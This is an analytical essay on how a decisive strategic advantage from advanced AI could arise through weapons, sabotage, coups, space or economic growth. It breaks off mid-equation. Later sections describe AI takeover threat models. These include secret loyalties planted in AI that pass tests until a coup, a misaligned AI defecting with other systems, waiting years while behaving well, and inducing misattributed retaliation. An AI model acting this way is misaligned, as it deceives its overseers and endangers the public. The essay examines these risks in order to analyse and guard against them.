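# Where a decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI is most likely to arise

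## What a decisive strategic advantage is and where one could arise

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Advanced AI might produce such a lead over everyone else faster, and for a smaller group, than earlier technologies could. Where this would happen is less clear. One state might disarm the others with weapons that AI designed, or one economy might outgrow all the rest. Or nobody might win on Earth, and the contest might move into space, where nearly all the energy and material are.

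Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research better, and each round may take less time than the last. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the mechanism. A country today cannot simply spend its output on more workers, but with AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra labour would produce more output to spend. Forethought adds that most economists do not expect AGI to speed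 up growth by much.

### A lead, hegemony, a decisive advantage and lock-in

People often use these four ideas interchangeably. A lead means only being ahead, and is most naturally measured by how long a rival would take to reach the same capability. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives his historical examples, in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

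Hegemony is predominance. Other states defer to a hegemon on many matters, but some can still refuse it or make it not worth compelling them. Writers use the term loosely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies "global hegemon" to a dominant military power, a dominant coalition and a global government, though a global government would have much more than predominance.

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could dominate the world, whether or not it chooses to. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. An actor that could wreck civilisation, and itself along with it, would be extremely dangerous but would still lack a decisive advantage.

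If the holder uses its advantage, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton may be a tyranny, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It may even be a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, so a singleton can arise by agreement, without any actor first gaining the power to dominate. Bostrom also notes that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, so a power that controlled the whole planet could still have rivals.

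Under the definition Forethought takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can be a pattern of change, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. A decisive strategic advantage makes lock-in easier but doesn't guarantee it, because the holder may give power back, or die and leave it to successors who want something else. *What is lock in* reports Riedel's way of connecting lock-in to decisive advantage, which requires an AGI singleton whose values also stay the same over time. Lock-in can also happen without a dominant actor. Two states might bind each other with a treaty that AGI enforces, or defence might require so many fewer resources than attack that a balance of power lasts indefinitely.

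### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the early nuclear age. The comparison usually includes the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Those years are a hard case for the definition because either the United States held a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or it never had one.

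Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into world control. It could have built up its arsenal, then threatened or carried out a first strike on the Soviet Union's capacity to develop a bomb. Bertrand Russell at times supported such a preventive war, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. Alternatively, the United States could have traded the monopoly for a world authority. The Baruch plan of 1946 was a step towards this. Under it, a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the Western side could easily outvote him. One participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* concludes that the United States probably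 had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet programme, but chose not to.

The size of the arsenal is evidence against this. The Department of Energy released the early stockpile figures only in December 1993. Those figures, from its *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), appear below beside a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for a standard collection of historical statistics.

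| US nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. In both series, the stockpile passed 123 only in 1949, when the first Soviet test ended the US monopoly. In May of that year, Harmon, Rice and colleagues were still assessing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff what a strategic air offensive would do, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949).

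It is also unclear what a few dozen bombs could have achieved. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide suggests that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and restocked quickly while its enemy was off balance, though by the table's figures restocking would have taken until about 1948. Another commenter replies that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Losing several more cities, if the bombers got through, might only have prompted the Red Army to advance across the rest of Europe.

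The United States probably had no decisive advantage for most of the period, and at best a doubtful one near the end. It had a long lead and could destroy some cities, but complete domination would have meant occupying or permanently policing the Soviet Union and inspecting everyone else for bomb programmes, which the bombs could not have done. Nobody can test the counterfactual, however, and someone who requires only the ability to stop the one rival then close to a weapon could reasonably conclude that the United States did have a decisive advantage.

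Whether a lead is decisive also depends on who holds it. A second participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that what counts as a decisive advantage varies with one's values, since a first strike would have killed millions of people in a war that the public could not have seen as self-defence. A government willing to do that has options that other governments lack. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues from the same history that the Americans were held back by fear of losing what they had, distrust within their own camp and the moral cost of mass killing, and that an AI system might feel none of these. A material lead that a human government could not use could therefore be decisive for an AI.

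Rivals' nuclear arsenals have made a decisive strategic advantage harder to gain since 1949. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state with a large technological edge would now have to overcome the strongest deterrents its rivals could build before the edge became decisive. LawAI goes further and treats deterrence, rather than AGI itself, as the most important element of the AGI race.

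### What a lead in time is worth

Whether a lead of a year matters depends on how much the leader can do in a year. Suppose two actors start from the same size and grow at the same steady exponential rate, and one of them starts earlier by a lead time L. If their stock of output, machines or weapons doubles every d years, the leader has had L/d more doublings than the follower. At any later date it is larger by the ratio

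2^(L/d)

According to Forethought, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. Forethought estimates that physical capital might double in about one year soon after AGI. A doubling time of one month is more speculative.

| Doubling time | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.6% larger | 2% larger | 10% larger |
| 1 year | 19% larger | 2 times | 16 times |
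| 1 month | 8 times | about 4,000 times | about 3 × 10^14 times |

The table is relevant to an old objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide. He argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate, and that a small group with a technical edge will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI would differ from most technologies.

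A factor of 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings. At the historical rate of growth that is a lead of 400 years, which no project has ever had, and at one doubling a month it is a lead of thirteen months. So AI would be unusual in the relevant way if it shortened doubling times enormously while the followers' delay stayed about the same. (Another commenter on the guide thinks Christiano's bar too high in any case, because an actor that could overpower the world's main armies would not need to outproduce the world.)

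Whether fast growth leads to a decisive advantage also depends on starting size. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital facing a world that owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months and overtake the rest of the world, provided the rest of the world did not grow. The American atomic bomb stockpile grew 85-fold in four years by the official count, doubling every seven or eight months, but it began so small that the growth came too late to give the United States a decisive advantage.

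The formula assumes that the follower grows no faster than the leader and that neither reaches a limit to growth. The first assumption fails when technology diffuses, because the follower can grow faster by copying, which shortens the lead. Forethought points to Japan and China, which for decades grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that others had worked to discover. The second assumption fails once the leader can no longer double, because a follower that is still doubling then closes the gap. Superexponential growth, which speeds up as an economy gets bigger, would instead widen a lead over time.

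### From Earth to the stars

Some of those limits are physical. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If energy use grew in proportion to output, thirteen more doublings of output would make it equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and another thirty-one would make it equal to the Sun's total emission. The last entry in the table above, a four-year lead at one doubling a month, is forty-eight doublings, which would require more power than the Sun emits.

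If it doubled every month, an economy confined to Earth would reach the first of these ceilings in just over a year. A leader one year ahead would be about 4,000 times larger than a follower for a while, but if it left the follower alone, the follower would reach its own ceiling and the ratio would collapse. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, either by force or by continuing to grow where the follower could not. Forethought describes the second option. A country that had reached 90% of world output through a temporary technological lead could take 90% of the Solar System's resources, which would make its lead permanent.

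Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, divides the contest into three stages. In the first, an actor may gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through mastery of self-replicating machines. If nobody does, actors compete in the second stage for the Solar System, where the prize is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output. If nobody wins that either, they compete in the third stage for the galaxy by trying to reach other stars first. Stone gives nearly all the weight to the first two stages.

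Access to space is a separate step between Earth and the Sun, because anyone who wants collectors around the Sun must first launch machinery from Earth. An actor that could stop others from launching would not need to conquer or outproduce them. They could keep their governments, their armies and all thirteen of Earth's doublings while one power alone went on to the other thirty-one. Even a state that was only a hegemon on Earth might attempt this kind of launch denial. Launch denial also matters to an actor that has already won on Earth, because on Bostrom's definition it has no singleton if an independent colony has escaped its control. Nuclear-armed states would have strong reason to resist, so launch denial may in practice require much of the military superiority that it seems to make unnecessary.

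## Winning by force on Earth

A state trying to win by force would have to turn a lead in AI research into control over other states, several of which have nuclear weapons. The table breaks this into four steps.

| Step | What must be true | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| A research lead becomes a large lead in capability | The leader's research speeds up and rivals cannot copy it in time | Leaks, spying, published research, or a plateau that lets rivals catch up |
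| Capability becomes weapons | AI finds something of great military value, and the armed forces build it and learn to use it before rivals do | Slow testing, production and training |
| Weapons disarm the rivals | The attacker can destroy or stop nearly all of their nuclear weapons | Hidden submarines, mobile launchers, launch on warning |
| Disarmed rivals submit | The attacker can enforce its terms everywhere, for as long as it wants | Resistance, cost, secret rearmament |

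If each step had a 60% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole sequence would have a 13% chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but they could well be higher for the later steps, because an AI able to design weapons far more advanced than anyone else's would probably also be good at finding submarines and running an occupation.

### Whether a gradual lead can become decisive

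Christiano objects that technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. His objection fits a world in which AI improves gradually and many projects share the progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that picture but argued that one project could still pull far enough ahead. He adopted Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

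He argues from military history that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910, roughly the odds of a chess player with a 400-point rating advantage. A state 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

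A project would still have to get that far ahead, but Kokotajlo thinks it could do so without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the biggest private hoard has the most to work with, even if all the others together innovate much faster. If a larger stock of innovations also speeds up research, the gap grows.

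The leader has to keep its hoarded innovations private. Research might run 10 to 100 times faster, but people would still do the leaking and spying, inside ordinary companies and governments and over much the same internet, so Kokotajlo expects leaks to increase only a little. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed another four years to make its first bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its innovations to survive, since investors already fund AI companies through years of losses. England tried and failed to hoard the technology of the early Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo points out that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

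Rivals might also form a coalition and shut the leader out of their own research. He replies that AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people who talk face to face, so a coalition would find that progress harder to share than traded goods. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive advantage.

In the scenario he finds most natural, a one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. At the low end, the lead would be well short of the 30 years his argument depends on.

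Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has H ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains r ideas a year. The follower then needs

L = H/r

years to reach the leader's present position. With 100 hoarded ideas and a pace of 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If public discoveries raise everyone's pace tenfold while the hoard stays the same, the lead falls to about five weeks. To keep its one-year lead, the leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas.

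He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, as a trailing project would if the projects shared nothing. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. On this corrected view, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

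The correction also applies to the earlier ratio 2^(L/d), where the lead time L stayed fixed while the doubling time d fell. If both fall tenfold, L/d stays the same, so faster growth does not increase the leader's advantage.

How well the original argument holds up depends on how much of the progress belongs to the leader. Kokotajlo still thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the review suggested that the social processes of leaking and copying may speed up less than the technology does, which would favour the leader more than earlier accelerations did. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but doubted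 that a smaller entity such as a company could.

### How long leads are in late 2026

Leads among AI companies are now short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and tracks which model is at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

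These figures somewhat understate how long a company stays ahead. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is within the margin of error or both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and the company held the top place for more than six months in total. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The best score had risen by about 16 points in the thirteen months since GPT-5, so a two-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

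Models whose weights anyone can download show how far a determined follower without a frontier laboratory might lag behind. Epoch AI estimates that these models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which are closer to military use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months with its own tests, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

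In a contest between states, the important gap is between the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to the best American models of the time, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. The gap may now be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, described an estimated lag of up to nine months, as the United States restricted the renting of chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

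Other reports make the gap look almost closed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference in performance at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A gap that is small in percentage terms can still amount to a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points, or about 5% of the best model's score, which corresponds to four months. Months are the better measure here because Kokotajlo's argument depends on how far ahead the leader is in time.

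Under his original conjecture, a lead of six to nine months would equal 30 industrial-era years only if progress were about 40 to 60 times faster than in the industrial era. A seven-week lead would require progress more than 200 times faster, which is beyond the top of his range. On present figures, a leading state could conceivably meet that threshold during a very fast takeoff, but a leading company with only its lead over other companies could not.

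A leader might double its lead by stopping rivals from copying its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (known as distillation), reuse methods and datasets that American companies have already proved, read their publications and pick up ideas through gossip. Spies may also steal secrets. An American leader would also have an advantage in computing power, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts at roughly 16 to one. The American lead is only about half a year so far despite this advantage, which is good evidence of how much copying helps.

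Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models did the rating. Anthropic also reported in its system card that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, but researchers can spend ten times as much on agents without making discoveries ten times as fast. The acceleration that would make a lead of months decisive may have begun, but nobody has yet measured anything close to a tenfold rise in the pace of research.

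### From capability to weapons

To win by force, the leader in AI has to use its better model to find something militarily new, then build it in quantity and train people or machines to use it. The blogger thezvi lists the usual candidates in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*: advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyber weapons and things nobody has yet thought of.

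*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, illustrates how faster science could affect military planning. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but the science of detecting them would already be fifty years ahead of where their designers expected it to be when the submarines retired.

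The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports wide disagreement about its premise. The chief executive of Microsoft wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science, if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and researchers keep those theories for longer. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a related criticism by JS Denain and Anson Ho, who argue that forecasts of very advanced technology often rely on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

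Armed forces also absorb new tools slowly. Several people Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor, and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A seven-month lead is short compared with the years a new submarine, satellite network or missile defence normally takes. Unless AI speeds up production as much as research, rivals will have the same designs before the leader has built many of the weapons.

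Past military spending suggests that a large and lasting advantage in research funding can fall well short of a decisive one. The United States invested about $78 billion in defence research and development in 2016, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, combined. After decades of such spending, it has the strongest armed forces in the world but still cannot disarm Russia or China. The comparison exaggerates the American funding advantage over these two rivals, because neither belongs to the OECD.

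Cyber weapons avoid much of the delay because an attacker can copy software at once, and planning might avoid it too. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive until several decisions later. If a trap closes after ten moves, a side whose AI can see twelve moves ahead can foresee the result, but a rival that sees only eight cannot avoid the trap. A modest difference in planning ability could then produce a sudden difference in results. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. Within months, a leader could most plausibly gain a tall advantage in cyber operations or planning. Whether the leader could win a war with that advantage depends on the enemy's nuclear weapons.

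### Removing a second strike

A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. As long as a rival can carry one out, an aggressor may defeat the rival's army and economy and still lose its own cities. States protect their ability to retaliate by hiding forces in the oceans or moving them around on land, and by making sure that someone can still give the order to fire.

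The attacker needs to find almost everything at about the same time. If a rival has n hidden launchers and the attacker destroys each independently with probability p, it destroys them all with probability p^n.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

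A system that destroys each launcher nine times out of ten is nearly useless for a disarming strike against 50 launchers. Missile defence could stop some of the surviving warheads, but the same arithmetic applies. A single missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If 50 survive and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one gets through.

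The weak point of this reassuring calculation is its assumption that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. One breakthrough could expose a whole class of launchers at once, in which case a rival with 200 submarines would be little safer than a rival with ten. People who worry about AI's effect on deterrence worry mostly about this kind of failure. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding their missile submarines as central to deterrence. Researchers have long tried to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a submarine's hull from the background and combine it with other signals, and AI already helps with this. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make it practical to deploy very sensitive magnetic detectors in large numbers. Nobody has confirmed such a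 discovery.

Submarines would remain hard to target even after a laboratory success. The attacker would have to spread a sensing network across a large area of ocean, track every submarine continuously and keep a weapon close enough to each. A rival would probably notice a programme of that size. It could respond with quieter submarines, decoys or interference, and its own AI, a few months behind the attacker's, would help design them.

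Mobile launchers on land are easier to see from above than submarines are. More satellites and drones, with AI to interpret their images, could plausibly find most of them most of the time. That would weaken deterrence, especially for a country with few submarines. But tunnels and decoys are cheap, and the attacker has to know where every launcher is when its weapons arrive, even though the launchers may have moved since it last looked.

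AI might matter soonest in attacks on command systems. Disabling them would prevent the whole arsenal from being launched, without the attacker having to find any submarines, and the attack might be carried out largely with software. But states have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications since early in the Cold War. They keep critical systems separate from ordinary networks and maintain several ways to pass on an order, and Britain's submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed. An attacker could not rehearse against the real system without revealing itself, so it would have to risk its own cities on a plan it had never fully tested.

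A state that feared such an attack could also plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicated one. This would make a disarming strike much less attractive, but it would increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that a technological edge must overcome the strongest deterrents a rival can build. That argument therefore holds up fairly well for a lead of months, but less well for a lead of years in fast-moving science. Whether a lead is decisive also depends heavily on what losses the attacker would accept. A government that would tolerate the destruction of a few of its cities needs much less certainty of disarming its rival than one that would tolerate none. The size of the rival's arsenal matters too, since an attacker that could disarm a country with a small arsenal might still be unable to disarm Russia.

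### From disarmament to control

A disarmed rival could still refuse to obey. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing to decisive AI for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes being much more powerful than an opponent from being able to impose one's values on it by morally acceptable means. He points out that the United States was clearly stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to secure the governments it wanted. A more extreme example he gives is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact.

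These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. India could conquer North Sentinel in an afternoon if it were willing to kill the islanders, and the United States lost those wars partly because it had limited reasons to win them and few soldiers willing to stay. AI could considerably reduce the shortage of soldiers. Machines that watched a population and enforced orders would not tire or go home, and voters in the attacking country would not mourn them. An attacker that has removed a rival's nuclear weapons may also not need to occupy the country. It could demand inspections and forbid advanced AI, threatening another strike if the rival refused.

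The two readings differ in how they treat the moral harm of domination. The ability to destroy other countries would be of little use to a democracy that wanted them to adopt its values freely. An actor that wanted only obedience could manage with much less power than Mateusz requires. Disarmament is the greater of the two obstacles under Bostrom's definition, which concerns complete domination and does not cover the moral harm involved.

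A lead that fell short of this could still be very dangerous. Mateusz considers a race in which decisive AI proves out of reach. Both sides might then build powerful AI weapons and settle into a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could grow into a direct one. Alternatively, the United States might gain an advantage that its rivals would fear, enough to win a war but only with heavy losses.

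### Preventive sabotage

Fear of this kind might stop a bid for dominance before it produced any weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's project to build a superintelligence that could dominate them or escape control. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Every leading state is vulnerable to such sabotage, so each has reason to hold back. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe that the great powers are already in it.

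The incentive is easy to write down. Let q be the chance that the leader's project will succeed and give it a decisive advantage, D the loss to the follower if that happens, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the expected cost of the sabotage, retaliation included. The follower gains by attacking if

s × q × D > C

Pruet and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing gradual and abrupt progress. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, q is low and a state that is behind has little reason to attack. If crossing some threshold would suddenly give the leader dominance, q is high, and the weaker state may prefer war now to subjection later. The sabotage thesis therefore depends on the same belief in abrupt advantage as the case for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz discusses, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that if superintelligence would give its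 first owner a decisive military advantage and states know it, the race to build it invites a first strike.

Critics of the thesis mainly doubt that a follower could tell when to act. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look from outside like the one before it, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make major discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Even with good information, agreeing on a threshold would be difficult. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A follower is unlikely to know which lead it must prevent if even the leader does not know what lead would be decisive.

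Sabotage might also fail to achieve much. Destroying a data centre leaves intact the researchers, their algorithms and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. The leader could rebuild in a better-protected place or spread the work across many sites. If sabotage delays the leader by only a few months, the follower has to keep repeating it, and each attack gives the leader another reason to retaliate. A follower seven months behind can also steal the model, which is easier than sabotage.

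Nuclear deterrence relies on a punishment that the victim can still carry out after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader gains a decisive advantage. If the follower waits until that advantage is plain, it is too late. The follower therefore has a reason to act early on weak evidence, which makes the situation less stable. Pruet and colleagues observe that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

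Even so, the thesis implies that a state is less likely to win openly by force. A leader would have to get through the most dangerous period without alarming its rivals, or have defences good enough to withstand their response. The threat of that response does not need to be reliable to have this effect. But if a leader discounts the threat and the follower carries it out, the likely outcome is a major war that leaves neither side in control of the world.

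### Seizing the leading state from within

Everything so far assumes that states act as units. When Kokotajlo withdrew his lead-time argument, he noted that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, together with "some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against it. Usually, he imagined that the company's own AI systems would have taken over the company first.

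*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize a state. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the administration running, and their refusal has stopped many would-be dictators. AI that could do their work would remove this check, because its owner would no longer need their cooperation.

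They describe three ways the danger could arise. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems be loyal to him personally, perhaps on the pretext of an emergency. The developers of AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that it passed every test and served the public until the day of the coup. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons, while everybody else had much weaker ones.

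In a coup, the lead that matters is over domestic institutions. A company seven weeks ahead of its competitors could never outfight China, but it might be far ahead of the courts, legislators and civil servants who are supposed to constrain it. Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from a coup, because no government can threaten its own capital with retaliation and whoever wins the coup inherits the arsenal.

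The plotters mainly have to wait for the armed forces to be automated. As long as people hold most of the weapons, a loyal AI can advise its owner and sabotage his opponents but cannot replace soldiers. The slow adoption that Danzig complained of therefore protects against a takeover, though an attractive new capability or a war could end it quickly. A secret loyalty could also be exposed, since several people would probably have to know of it and auditors with access to the model might find it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent audits, systems that put obeying the law ahead of obeying any individual, and access to strong capabilities for more than one group.

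A coup in the leading state does not by itself give the new rulers control of the world. They have that state's power, but they face the same foreign submarines as the government they replaced. They would hold a decisive advantage only if the state already had one, or if they could use the state's power to gain one. But a coup does change who decides whether to use force. A small group with no voters, and no generals who might refuse orders, could accept risks and casualties that deterred other governments, including the American government during its nuclear monopoly.

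A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could follow much the same path without a human leader. In 2019, Kokotajlo worried most about the leading project's own AI. He later described the takeover as a coup in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect and form a new coalition. Such an AI would start with access to the best research and to many copies of itself. If governments and companies in several countries were already using the same model, it could act in all those countries at once, which no national army can do.

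Deterrence would also work badly against an AI. Nuclear retaliation threatens cities and people, and an AI might care about neither. A government might not know whom to retaliate against, or might wrongly believe that another state was responsible. An AI could try to cause that mistake.

An AI's dependence on the physical world is the best reason to doubt that it would succeed quickly. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them, and an AI that provoked a nuclear war before machines could do this work would probably destroy itself. Mateusz notes that an AI system could be capable of taking over or badly destabilising civilisation without being a tool that reliably gives one country dominance. Short leads also provide some protection, since rival companies could use models of nearly equal strength to detect and resist the AI, unless those models joined it. The AI might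 do best to behave well for years while people built the robots and factories it needed to operate without human help.

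## Outgrowing the rest of the world economically

A country whose economy grew much larger than all the others combined might not need to disarm any of them. In an August 2025 piece for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He set aside military intervention and considered only whether the economics would work. He calls the argument speculative.

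### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Once a country can turn its output into robot workers, doubling its workers, machines and materials together would roughly double production. This alone gives fast growth at a steady rate. If some of the new workers do research, growth speeds up, because technology also improves and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

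Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY0), so it can only describe the period before growth hits some limit.

Under ordinary exponential growth, shares stay the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 3% a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century. Under the hyperbolic equation, the larger economy also has the higher growth rate, so the ratio between them rises.

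Suppose two countries follow the equation with the same k, and neither trades with the other nor copies from it. If the leader starts r times as large as the follower, it will be R times as large once its own output has grown by a factor of

(R − 1) / (r − 1)

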